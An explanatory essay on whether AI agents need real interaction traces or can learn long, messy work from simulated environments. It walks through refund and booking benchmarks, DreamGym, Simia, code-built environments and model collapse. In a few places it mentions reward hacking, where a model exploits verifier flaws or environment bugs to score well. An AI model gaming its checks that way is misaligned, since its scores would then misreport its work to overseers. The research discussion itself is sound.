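# Do AI agents need records of real work to learn long, messy tasks?

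## What interaction traces are and how agents learn from them

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps. It calls a tool (a database lookup, a web search, a command in a terminal), reads the result and chooses the next action. An interaction trace, also called a trajectory, is the step-by-step record of the actions, responses and outcome of one attempt. Developers train agents on these traces. Some come from real users, live systems and working organisations, and others from simulations, which cost less and which developers can run repeatedly. Researchers disagree about whether simulated traces can replace real ones, especially for work that takes a person days and has no clear test of success. The answer affects how soon agents could do such work. It also affects two arguments about AI risk, one about how fast AI systems could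 improve themselves and the other about which dangerous skills they could practise without touching the outside world.

### A refund, from instruction to score

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete trace of a disputed refund. A customer, Chen Silva, has received two tablets and wants to return the more expensive one and get the $989.70 back on a credit card. Silva gives a name and a zip code but doesn't remember the order number. The agent looks up the account, opens the profile and reads all four of Silva's orders. It finds the tablet, offers to refund the Mastercard and, after Silva agrees, tries to issue the return.

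That would break the shop's rules. Refunds may go only to the original means of payment or to a gift card already in the customer's profile, and Silva had paid with a gift card. Uddin and colleagues added a software check that most agents lack. It stops the call and returns the reason. Silva calls this ridiculous, then accepts the gift card. The second call goes through and the attempt scores 1 out of 1.

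Everything the agent deals with here is its environment: the order database, the tools and Silva, whose part a language model plays. A training environment is software of this sort that also hands out a score. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the standard formal description. The environment has a state, which the agent cannot observe in full (the whole database, plus whatever Silva wants and has not yet mentioned). Each action changes the state, perhaps with some randomness, and yields an observation and a reward. At step *t* the agent has only the history so far,

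h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, …, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t),

where the o's are observations, the a's actions and the r's rewards. Its policy, π(a_t | h_t), is the probability it gives to each possible next action. Training means changing the model's internal parameters so that the policy earns more reward.

The score comes from a verifier, which is a test, program or model that checks whether an attempt succeeded. Silva's case belongs to a family of customer-service tests that began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The *τ-bench* verifier gives a score of 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct version and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as the sum refunded. Otherwise the score is 0. The verifier doesn't check the route the conversation took. Sometimes the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. In another trace from Uddin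 and colleagues, a traveller demands to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules make non-cancellable, and the agent earns full marks by refusing.

This scoring method can miss broken rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still score 1 if it issues the return without asking the customer to confirm, which the rules require. Such flaws matter more in training than in testing, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores well. Interviewees told Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that a key mark of quality in a training environment is resistance to "reward hacking", where a model exploits these flaws to score well.

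### Two ways to learn from traces

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example traces. The examples can come from human staff, but developers have more often generated them with a stronger model. The quality of the examples limits how well the model can learn the task. Silva's trace has a perfect score, but a model that copied all of it would also learn to offer the Mastercard first.

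Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no examples. The model tries the same task many times, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation, the adjustment for attempt *i* is proportional to

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where r_i is the attempt's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose the agent tries Silva's refund eight times and succeeds twice. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing, so the tasks have to sit near the edge of what it can do. Every step within an attempt also receives the same A_i. Over ten steps that is tolerable. Over a thousand it is a very thin signal about which step was the mistake.

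A developer can run SFT from a file of recordings, but RL of this kind needs an environment that responds to actions nobody has taken before. The recording of Silva's conversation contains no reply to an agent that offers the gift card at once. So even a company with a million real support transcripts doesn't yet have an environment for RL. It must build a simulator, perhaps using the transcripts, or let a partly trained agent deal with real customers.

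### Five levels of realism

The same refund can take place in settings that differ a great deal in how much of them is real.

| Level | Order records and tools | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined | A language model writes whatever a lookup would have returned | A language model |
| 2. Code with invented data | A working database of made-up people and orders | A language model |
| 3. Code built from real artefacts | An offline copy of a real shop's catalogue, returns rules and past orders | A language model, perhaps briefed from old complaints |
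| 4. Live systems, simulated users | The shop's own order and payment systems | A language model |
| 5. Live systems, real users | The shop's own order and payment systems | Someone who wants the money back |

The first level has no database. For example, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) instructs a language model to act as the environment and return exactly what the real one would, including errors. The model keeps notes on the episode so that an order it listed early on does not vanish later. It also consults a store of knowledge that the developers rebuilt from real traces, so even this level can include some real experience.

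Silva's case sits at the second level. Yao and colleagues designed the simplest plausible database by hand and had GPT-4 write code to fill it with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Each tool is a short Python function that gives the same result every time. Each attempt at a retail task cost them about 61 cents in 2024, including the customer. The customer is imagined, though, so the levels describe the parts of an environment better than the whole. In some tests the customer can act as well as talk. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a later telecom version in which agent and user both have tools, as in real technical support.

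The real artefacts at the third level are products of real work, such as a code repository or a finished spreadsheet, rather than traces of it. A repository holds the finished files and usually a history of saved versions, but not what the programmer read first, the fixes that failed before anyone saved them, or the chat in which a colleague explained what the client had meant. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, notes that a dataset can be full of finished financial models in Excel and contain no record of anyone building one. Similarly, the shop's ledger would show Silva's refund of $989.70 to a gift card but nothing about the argument. An environment built from real artefacts gives the agent a realistic starting point and sometimes realistic tests, but the traces the agent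 produces there are still simulated.

Real-world traces contain responses from real users, live systems or an actual organisation. They begin at the fourth level, where only the systems are real. Li, Jin and colleagues write that developers avoid training in real settings because of cost, safety, privacy and conditions that nobody can reproduce. The last is a particular problem for RL, because the calculation above needs eight attempts from the same starting point. A shop, for example, cannot have the same annoyed customer begin the same conversation eight times. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes one compromise, in which developers tried out their methods in simulation before moving up to the real environment for final training.

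### Long tasks and messy tasks

A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. A messy task has unclear goals, missing information, changing conditions, other people involved, or no clear test of success. The two often occur together in real jobs, which is probably why people confuse them, but they are separate properties. Translating a large program into another language, with a complete set of tests to pass, is long and fairly clean. A refund request can be messy and might take only ten minutes to settle, as when the customer says the tablet arrived cracked, warehouse staff say it did not, and the rules cover neither case.

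Silva's refund is neither long nor messy. Yao and colleagues capped each attempt at 30 actions. They also rewrote each customer's instructions until only one outcome was correct, running every retail task more than 40 times to find leftover ambiguities. Removing ambiguity is sensible in a test, but an agent that trains only on such tasks gets little practice at deciding what a vague customer wants.

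Length also makes tasks harder, because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, not the model. A rise in the time horizon is not direct evidence that a model handles messy tasks better.

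### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Not enough data" can mean a shortage of quantity, quality or coverage. Forethought credits this distinction to Herbie Bradley and uses it to argue that data shortages would slow a self-accelerating phase of AI research but not stop it. A shortage of quantity means the developer has too few examples of a kind it already has, such as refunds like Silva's. A shortage of quality means the examples show the right skill at too low a level, such as transcripts from trainees when the developer needs transcripts from the one employee who can calm anybody down. A shortage of coverage means the dataset lacks the skill or knowledge altogether. For example, a dataset of ordinary refunds, however large, doesn't include a bank reversing a payment three weeks later.

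Simulation helps most obviously with quantity. It can also help with quality where a verifier can pick out the better attempts. Coverage looks hardest, since whoever builds the simulator has to know what is missing. A small experiment by Yao and colleagues shows how much depends on what a model has already learned from human text. When they deleted the written rules from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, lost 4.4 percentage points on the retail tasks, where the rules are close to common sense, and 22.4 on the airline tasks, which have odd rules about baggage and fare classes. The models are now old, but the contrast makes sense because general knowledge fills in for missing data where an organisation behaves as one would guess. Much of the mess in real work comes from organisations behaving in ways one would not guess.

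### Where the claim comes from

Roboticists encountered this problem first. A robot controller that works perfectly in a simulator can fail on the actual machine because the simulator gets friction, wear or sensor delays slightly wrong. This drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap. A common remedy is to vary the simulator's settings at random during training, so that real conditions resemble those the controller has trained on. This works when the designers know which settings to vary.

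The usual reference for language-model agents is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by two reinforcement-learning researchers (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They argue that imitating human text is running out as a source of progress, and that agents must now learn mainly from data they generate by acting in an environment. They expect any fixed procedure for making synthetic data to fall behind as the agent improves. They also want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action rather than an expert's prior judgement of it. For a refund, the reward might depend on whether the customer comes back rather than whether the result matches a database prepared by an annotator. They write that reinforcement-learning agents had already mastered board games and video games in simulators but had not progressed to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

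The essay is only partly a case for real-world data, though people cite it as one. Its main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. None of that generated experience came from users or organisations. Silver and Sutton even count measurements from a materials simulator as a possible grounded reward. They ask for interaction, which can be artificial where the rules are exact.

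Sutton has since gone further, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview he gave alongside his co-founder Khurram Javed. He argues that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it contains other agents, and that nobody can synthesise what is going on in another person's mind. That objection applies directly to Silva, a customer invented by a language model. The interviewer replied that the newest self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and that it seems to work. Javed answered that teams of engineers had to build those simulators, find where they failed on the road and fix them. He would still use simulators, provided the agent builds and corrects its own.

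### Three versions of the claim, and how to test them

The claim that agents need real experience can mean three things. The strongest version is that agents need real traces in bulk, and that no amount of simulation will teach long, messy work without them. Sutton's later remarks come close to this. A more modest version is that real traces are necessary only for building simulators and checking whether they are right. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a system of this type called Simia, in which a language model started from a handful of real traces and produced over 90,000 artificial steps. The weakest version is that real traces only speed learning up, so that an agent trained without them reaches the same skill later or with more computing power. If the strongest claim is right, only firms with a great many customers can build a good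 refund agent. If the second is right, a few hundred transcripts might be enough, and if the weakest is right, computing power is enough.

The cleanest test is to train one model on 10,000 real traces and an identical model on 10,000 synthetic ones, then compare them. A win for the real traces wouldn't show which of the three claims is right, because all three allow that result at equal size. The claims differ on what happens as the developer adds more synthetic traces. If ten times as many close the gap, real data was convenient but not necessary. If the gap remains however many the developer adds, the bulk claim gains support. The same kind of test can swap whole environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, compares agents trained in simulated search with agents trained on a live search engine.

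Another test removes real traces from the training data in stages. If agents need real traces only as seeds, performance should fall little when the number drops from 10,000 to 500, but a lot when the last 500 are removed. If agents need them in bulk, performance should keep falling at every stage.

Either way, the final measurement has to come from real use. An agent that trains with simulated customers and then does well with them may have learned the simulator's quirks. Li, Jin and colleagues found that researchers have established ways to check whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on whether it is faithful to what it imitates.

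Another difficulty is that nearly every experiment of this type uses information about the real world that isn't in the traces. Both the language model being trained and the one playing the customer have already read an enormous amount of human writing, including complaints about refunds. Engineers also bring in real experience when they notice that a simulated customer gives in too easily and fix it, which is Javed's point about self-driving cars. A researcher who counts only the real traces will therefore overstate what the simulation achieved on its own.

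## Training in environments imagined by a language model

At the first level of realism, a second language model replaces the database and the tools. The developer gives this simulator a description of each tool, the history of the episode and the agent's latest action. The simulator then writes the tool's response, and often decides the score at the end. *CM2* (2026), which presents an RL method for tool use, calls this "the dominant paradigm" for avoiding the engineering work that real interfaces require.

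*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much a language model has to make up when it simulates an environment. An airline agent looks up a customer called Nina Cho. The simulator has no customer records, and the sample trace in its instructions contains no such lookup. So it invents a profile consistent with the conversation so far, adding an email address, a street in New York, a date of birth and a credit card.

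A simulator can get facts wrong and still teach an agent the right lesson, provided that it is consistent and applies the right rules. For an agent learning to handle bookings, it hardly matters where a customer lives, but it matters a good deal if her credit card is different 20 steps later or if the simulator lets the agent cancel a non-cancellable ticket.

### DreamGym

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamGym, a system built at Meta that runs RL entirely inside an environment simulated by a language model. The researchers tested it against RL in the original environments.

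They begin by training the simulator, which they call an experience model. They take a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a collection of recorded traces from the target environment. A stronger model adds an explanation to each recorded step of why the action led to the next state. The small model then learns to write the explanation first and the next state second, by minimising

L = E[ −log P(R* | s_t, a_t, H_t, D_k) − log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, R*, H_t, D_k) ],

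where s_t is the current state, a_t the action, R* the explanation, H_t the history and D_k a set of k similar past examples. The states are tidied text. For a shopping site, the simulator writes a list of products and buttons and leaves out the page's code.

The similar examples come from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. It starts with the recorded traces and grows as the agent generates new ones. At each step, the system retrieves the entries closest to the current state and action and gives them to the simulator, which then invents fewer facts.

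The simulator also writes new tasks, as variations on ones that the agent sometimes solves. Chen and colleagues rank tasks by the variance of the scores over n attempts,

V = (1/n) Σ (r_i − r̄)².

When scores are 0 or 1, V equals p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It peaks at 0.25, when half the attempts succeed. A refund task that the agent completes in two of eight attempts gets 0.19, and one that it never completes gets 0. V is the square of the σ in the RL formula given earlier, so the ranking favours tasks the agent can learn from. The agent then trains with ordinary RL. The simulator gives a reward of 1 at the last step if it judges the task complete, and 0 otherwise.

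All these parts contribute. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, success fell from 63.9% to 59.2% without the replay buffer, to 57.3% without new tasks and to 55.8% without the written explanations.

Chen and colleagues used three benchmarks to compare DreamGym with RL on real rollouts. "Real" here means that the agent acted in the benchmark's own software, not in a live shop with customers. WebShop is a mock store with 1.18 million real products. ALFWorld is a household simulation that the agent controls through text, and WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop and a forum. An episode often has about ten steps. The table shows success rates averaged over three small models and two RL algorithms.

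| Benchmark | RL in the benchmark, 80,000 steps | DreamGym alone | DreamGym, then 5,000 benchmark steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena-Lite | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

Chen and colleagues describe DreamGym alone as on par with ordinary RL on WebShop and ALFWorld. That description is fair for WebShop, where DreamGym won two of six comparisons and came close in most of the others, but generous for ALFWorld, where it lost all six.

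The WebArena-Lite result, which appears to be the strongest, is measured against a weak baseline. The team could run only four sessions at once in the original environment, some attempts failed to execute, and the benchmark scored some tasks incorrectly. The paper's text also gives success rates above 30% on WebArena-Lite, but the highest figure in its results table is 14.5%. The result suggests that a simulator can help a lot when the original environment is nearly unusable for RL.

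The last column shows results after a short period of real interaction. Average success rose by about seven points on both WebShop and ALFWorld, and the agents beat those trained only in the benchmark in nine of twelve comparisons, with a sixteenth as many RL steps. When resources are limited, simulated practice followed by a little real practice seems to work better than real practice alone, at least for ten-step tasks.

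The paper lists DreamGym alone as using zero real data, but this counts only the agent's own RL steps. The WebShop simulator learned from 3,600 recorded traces, including 1,600 human demonstrations. The ALFWorld simulator used 5,200 traces, and the WebArena simulator used 4,800, many of them from top agents on the public leaderboard. At ten steps per trace, these come to roughly 36,000 to 52,000 steps for each simulator, so the actual reduction in real data on WebShop is closer to half than to 94%. Smaller sets of traces worked less well, but a simulator trained on 10,000 recorded steps still produced WebShop agents that succeeded more than half the time. This fits the modest version of the claim about real experience, that building the simulator requires real traces, but not a large number of them.

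### Simia

Li, Inan and colleagues built Simia, which has one variant for SFT and one for RL. In the SFT variant, one model first discards seed traces that are incomplete or illogical. A language model then receives one of the remaining seeds, the tool descriptions and the organisation's rules, and writes an entire trace in a single call, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the results. Simple rules then repair broken formatting and remove traces that call non-existent tools, but they don't check whether the invented results are right.

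For customer service, Li, Inan and colleagues generated 90,000 new traces from about 5,000 seed traces. That is more seeds than the "handful" in the survey description mentioned earlier, and the output was whole traces rather than steps. The seeds came from APIGen-MT, a dataset of simulated conversations, so no real customers were involved at any stage. They also prompted the model to write about as many turns as the seed had, so the procedure produces more short conversations but not longer ones.

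Li, Inan and colleagues tested the trained models on τ²-bench, a corrected successor to the refund tests of Yao and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. These are average success rates over the airline and retail tasks:

| Model | Before training | Trained on the seeds only | Simia SFT | Simia SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7% | 30.4% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 35.7% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
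| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.9% | | 58.9% | |

The largest model scored 56.0% on airline tasks and 61.7% on retail tasks. Its average is above GPT-4o's 54.2% but below the 63.2% of o4-mini and the 67.6% of GPT-5, the two models that wrote the training traces. The gains could therefore come mostly from distillation, the transfer of skill from a strong model to a weaker one. Li, Inan and colleagues argue that Simia does more than distillation because it widens the range of tasks, but they accept that the model writing the traces limits their quality. Distillation is useful for building a cheap agent to handle refunds, but it gives no evidence about how the strongest model would learn something that no existing model can do.

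Reliability is also a concern. On retail tasks, the 32B Simia model's score fell from 61.7% to 38.6% when it had to succeed in all three attempts. The score of xLAM-2, a 70B model, fell less, from 63.2% to 46.5%. On airline tasks the Simia model held up better than xLAM-2, so neither model was consistently more reliable.

Li, Inan and colleagues also ran the equal-size comparison. On τ²-bench, 5,000 synthetic traces trained a better agent than the 5,000 seeds. The two did about equally well on OfficeBench, which tests work across office applications, and on AgentBench, a set of web and operating-system tasks. Adding more synthetic traces improved the results. This pattern fits the weaker claims, although the "real" traces came from models acting in benchmark software or, for τ²-bench, from other simulated conversations. For OfficeBench, Simia started with only 76 tasks, each using one application,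 and produced 30,000 examples aimed at work with several applications. With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.6%, up from 25.9% with the seeds alone.

In the RL variant, o4-mini simulates the tools for up to 40 rounds, using one sample trace for reference, and judges whether the attempt succeeded. Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-7B did better on OfficeBench after RL in the simulator than after the same training in the benchmark's own software. It completed 64.7% of tasks with two applications, compared with 60.8%, and 34.5% of those with three, compared with 28.6%. Li, Inan and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave more useful feedback. When the agent tried to book a meeting at a bad time, the original software returned a fixed error message, while the simulator's message explained that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. If so, the simulator was better for training because it was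 less faithful to the original software. A gap of four to six points in one model is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

### A thousand real traces against a thousand synthetic ones

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison. They used the same agent to collect 1,000 successful traces in a benchmark and 1,000 in a simulator of it. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the benchmark traces, the simulator traces, 500 of each, or all 2,000.

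In both WebShop and SciWorld, a text-based laboratory, the agent learned about as much from the simulator's synthetic traces as from the same number of real traces from the benchmark. In SciWorld, the combined set of 2,000 traces did better than either kind alone, but it was also twice as large, so this doesn't show that the two kinds complement each other. In WebShop, the mixed sets gave the most stable gains.

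However, the simulator had already learned from far more real experience than it replaced. Li, Wang and colleagues trained it on 40,000 traces from SciWorld and 70,000 from WebShop, which GPT-4o had generated in the benchmarks' own software. The WebShop total is 70 times the 1,000 synthetic traces that the simulator produced for that benchmark. In SciWorld, the simulator also began each episode with a full description of every room, including things the agent couldn't see.

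The swap shows that a good simulator's output can substitute for real traces, but not that real traces are unnecessary. A company that already had 70,000 real traces could train on them directly, unless it needed responses to actions that nobody had taken, as it would for RL.

The amount of real data a simulator needs also depends on how open the environment is. In household and laboratory simulations, the simulator's accuracy stopped improving at around 20,000 traces. In WebShop, it kept improving up to about 70,000. For a collection of software tools with very varied outputs, it was still improving at 160,000 examples. Messy work resembles the tool collection more than the household, so simulators may need more real data for the kind of work where it is hardest to get.

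The episodes in all these experiments are short. Li, Wang and colleagues capped trace collection at 50 turns, compared with 40 rounds in Simia's RL and about ten steps in DreamGym. A person doing a week-long job might take thousands of steps.

### Do errors compound?

The standard objection to long imagined episodes is that a simulator's errors compound, just as an agent's do. If each simulated response has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all n are right is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for DreamGym's ten steps, about 61% for 50 steps and 0.7% for 500. By this argument, an imagined environment is adequate for processing refunds but nearly useless for a month of bookkeeping.

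The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that a single error ruins the run. *From Word to World* contains figures that test these assumptions. Li, Wang and colleagues measured how often the simulator's next response exactly matched the benchmark's. They also let agents play whole episodes in the simulator, replayed the same actions in the benchmark, and divided the resulting success rate by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the benchmark. A ratio of 100% means that plans made in the simulator worked as well as plans made in the benchmark. The figures are for their Qwen2.5-7B simulator, and the ratios are averages over seven agents.

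| Environment | Single responses exactly right | Success retained on replay |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text adventure games) | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 67% |

At 70.6% accuracy per response, only 3% of ten-step runs in TextWorld would be free of errors, but agents retained 92% of their success. Most of the "errors" were probably differences in wording that exact-match scoring counts as mistakes. The same calculation for WebShop gives 10%, compared with 67% in practice. The 0.99ⁿ calculation is therefore too pessimistic for short episodes, because many errors do no harm.

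Errors also cluster in tool calls that should change the environment. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models the full contents of an environment and a tool's code, then asked them to predict the effect of a single call to that tool. The models got the resulting state right at least 99% of the time when the call should change nothing, but got it exactly right in only 10% to 23% of cases when it should change something. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% for calls that should make one change, and no model exceeded 4% for calls that should make five.

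These figures overstate the problem somewhat. An exact match requires predicting details such as timestamps, which no model could do. Some of the groups are also very small, and the models in the main test answered without the step-by-step reasoning that DreamGym and Simia both use. Even so, a simulator could average 99% accuracy by handling lookups very well while still simulating the actions that matter poorly.

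Many of these failures also can't be seen when they happen, because the feedback is right even though the state is wrong. Four of the seven models gave exactly the right feedback in 50% to 64% of the cases where an action should have changed three or more items and they got the state wrong. In Silva's refund, this would be a message that the money had gone to the gift card while the balance stayed the same. A ten-step episode might end before anyone looks at the balance again, but in a long one the agent could take a hundred more steps that depend on it.

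The agent's behaviour matters too. In WebShop, plans that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made in the simulator retained 82% of their success, but those of the much weaker GPT-4o-mini retained only 16%. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to weaker agents taking actions that were missing from the simulator's training traces, which all came from GPT-4o. This is a problem for RL, in which an agent starts out weak and deliberately tries unusual actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls the result hallucination drift and treats it as an open problem.

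There are partial remedies, and most of them use some real data. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained a SciWorld simulator on traces from four different agents instead of one, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 49% to 81%. When they started WebShop episodes from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes DynaWeb, a web system whose developers update the simulator during training and mix in a small share of real expert traces.

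None of this shows what happens at 500 steps. The simple calculation overstates the chance of failure by treating harmless errors as fatal, and understates it by assuming that errors are no more common when an action changes many things at once, as actions in an organisation tend to.

### Whether training needs a faithful simulator

Chen and colleagues write that training needs only experience that is diverse, informative and causally grounded, not "perfectly realistic environments". The lunch-break example and the TextWorld result support them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a related finding from a project called BehR. A predicted web page can be almost identical to the real one but omit the product the agent is looking for, while a page that looks quite different can still lead to the correct click. Similarity to the real page is therefore a poor measure of how useful a simulator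 is.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem. It gives a minimum for how much an agent improves in the real environment after training in the simulated one. The minimum is the improvement inside the simulator, minus a penalty for changing the policy too fast, minus a penalty for simulator error equal to

2 [ ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² ].

Here ε_R is the largest error in the reward for any action, and R_max is the largest possible reward per step. ε_P is the largest gap between the real and simulated probabilities of what happens next. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter.

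Chen and colleagues take this to mean that reward accuracy and consistent transitions matter, while strict fidelity does not. But ε_P itself measures fidelity, using the tidied text instead of the raw page. Their position is therefore only that a simulator may leave out irrelevant detail, as long as it gets the consequences of actions right.

The squared term also makes the guarantee weaken quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose the rewards are perfectly accurate, ε_P is 0.01 and R_max is 1. For a horizon of ten steps (γ = 0.9), the penalty is 3.6 out of a maximum total reward of 10. For 50 steps (γ = 0.98), the penalty is 98, which exceeds the maximum total reward of 50, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Training may still work well in such cases, because the bound describes the worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that small errors are harmless over long tasks.

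In messy work, it is hard to know which details are irrelevant. Designers can safely leave the page's headers out of a simulated shop, but a remark in an old company email may decide whether a client accepts a report three weeks later. A simulator that omitted the email would never teach an agent to look for it. Li, Jin and colleagues make a similar complaint about synthetic environments in general. They say that developers simplify the possible states and actions to save money, which tends to remove the dependencies between distant steps that make long tasks hard.

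### Model collapse

An older objection applies to training on any model output. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when each generation learns from text written by the one before, a process they called model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and the output becomes narrower and eventually wrong.

Suppose one refund dispute in a thousand involves a bank reversing a payment. A sample of 1,000 traces has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no such dispute. A model that learns only from a sample without these disputes may stop generating them. If it does, later models trained only on the previous model's output will have no examples to learn from.

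Two replies appeared in the same year. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that the collapse depends on discarding the original data. When they kept that data and added each new generation's output to it, performance did not keep getting worse. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues, in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that filtering synthetic examples with a verifier, even an imperfect one, could also prevent the decline. People who cite the 2024 result as proof that synthetic data cannot work are therefore overreaching, because it applies to one careless procedure.

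DreamGym partly resembles the safer procedure, because its replay buffer starts with recorded traces and adds new ones. The filtering reply is weaker here, because in DreamGym and Simia's RL variant, the model that writes the responses also judges whether the attempt succeeded. *From Word to World* picked its successful synthetic traces the same way. If the simulator wrongly allows refunds to any card, it will approve traces that break the shop's rule. An environment written as code can check success more independently. But no filter can restore the bank reversal once it is missing from the traces, because filters only remove traces.

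## Training in environments written as code

In an environment written as code, a database holds the state and ordinary functions change it. When Silva's refund goes to the gift card, the balance rises by $989.70 and stays there, whether the agent looks at it on the next step or 300 steps later. Language models are poor at keeping track of such changes, as Liu, Hui and colleagues found when they asked seven of them to predict what a tool call would change. Code also suits RL because a developer can start hundreds of copies of the same shop from the same state, and a verifier can compare the database before and after each attempt.

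A language model's mistakes vary between attempts, but a bug in an environment's code, such as an error in a refund function, is there every time, and an agent may learn to exploit it. Someone also has to write the code, which is why hand-built tests cover so few settings. τ²-bench, for example, covers only an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Newer systems use a language model or a set of fixed rules to write the code, and they differ in how much real material they start with.

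### A thousand environments from a hundred names

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model, a pipeline that turns 100 popular domain names into 1,000 working environments. GPT-5 does nearly all the writing:

1. It invents scenarios, such as an online shop or a travel service. A filter keeps those in which users create, change or delete records, drops near-duplicates and limits how many come from any one category.
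2. For each scenario, it writes ten tasks that a user might want done.
3. It designs a database with the tables those tasks need, then fills it with invented records so that every task should be possible from the start.
4. It specifies a set of tools and writes the Python code behind them.
5. For each task, it writes a check that compares the database before and after an attempt.

The pipeline runs each piece of code and returns any error message to GPT-5 for repair, up to five times. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and costs less than a dollar to generate.

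Every table and tool in these environments exists to support a task, because the tasks are created first. In a real office, by contrast, most files have nothing to do with the job at hand, and nobody has checked that the job is possible.

The final score still comes from a language model, GPT-5, which reads the trace and the result of the database check, then gives 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues also tried simpler verifiers. Their 8B model succeeded on 26.4% of τ²-bench tasks after training with a judge that read only the trace, no better than before training. It reached 29.6% with the database check alone and 33.5% with both. They blame the weakness of the check on faults in the environments, which can make a correct attempt look like a failure.

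Such faults are common. Two language models reviewed 100 of the environments, and one found bugs in 74 of them and the other in 83. By their count, the bugs blocked 11% to 14% of the tasks, though many affected only unusual inputs. A task that no agent can complete mostly wastes computing power, because every attempt gets the same score and the RL formula given earlier then makes no adjustment. A verifier that passes one good attempt and fails another does more harm, because training then pushes the model away from something that worked.

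Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 526 of the environments, with 1,024 environment copies running at each step. They tested the trained models on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, and τ²-bench is the customer-service test. MCP-Universe uses real online services for maps, financial data and browsing. Agents reach these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. To compare code environments directly with simulated ones, the team also trained the same models on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the environment's responses.

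| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | Imagined by GPT-5 | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.9% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| | 8B | 53.8% | 52.5% | 65.9% |
| | 14B | 61.3% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.8% | 13.7% | 22.6% |
| | 8B | 26.4% | 31.3% | 33.5% |
| | 14B | 36.7% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| | 8B | 6.7% | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| | 14B | 8.4% | 10.6% | 12.3% |

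Environments written as code did better than imagined ones in all nine comparisons, and on τ²-bench, training in the imagined environments left two of the three models worse than before. On OfficeBench, however, Li, Inan and colleagues trained a better agent with their simulator than with the benchmark's own software. Each team got the better result from the method it was proposing, which may partly explain the difference. It is also possible that helpful error messages matter more in small office tasks and a consistent database matters more elsewhere.

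Some of the gains are small. The MCP-Universe percentages imply about 180 tasks, so the 8B model solved roughly eight more when its score rose from 6.7% to 11.2%. Training on EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 code environments, gave the 8B model a higher score on τ²-bench (39.4%) but lowered its BFCLv3 score to 36.8%. EnvScaler's developers built it from existing tasks, which Wang and colleagues suggest may overlap with τ²-bench.

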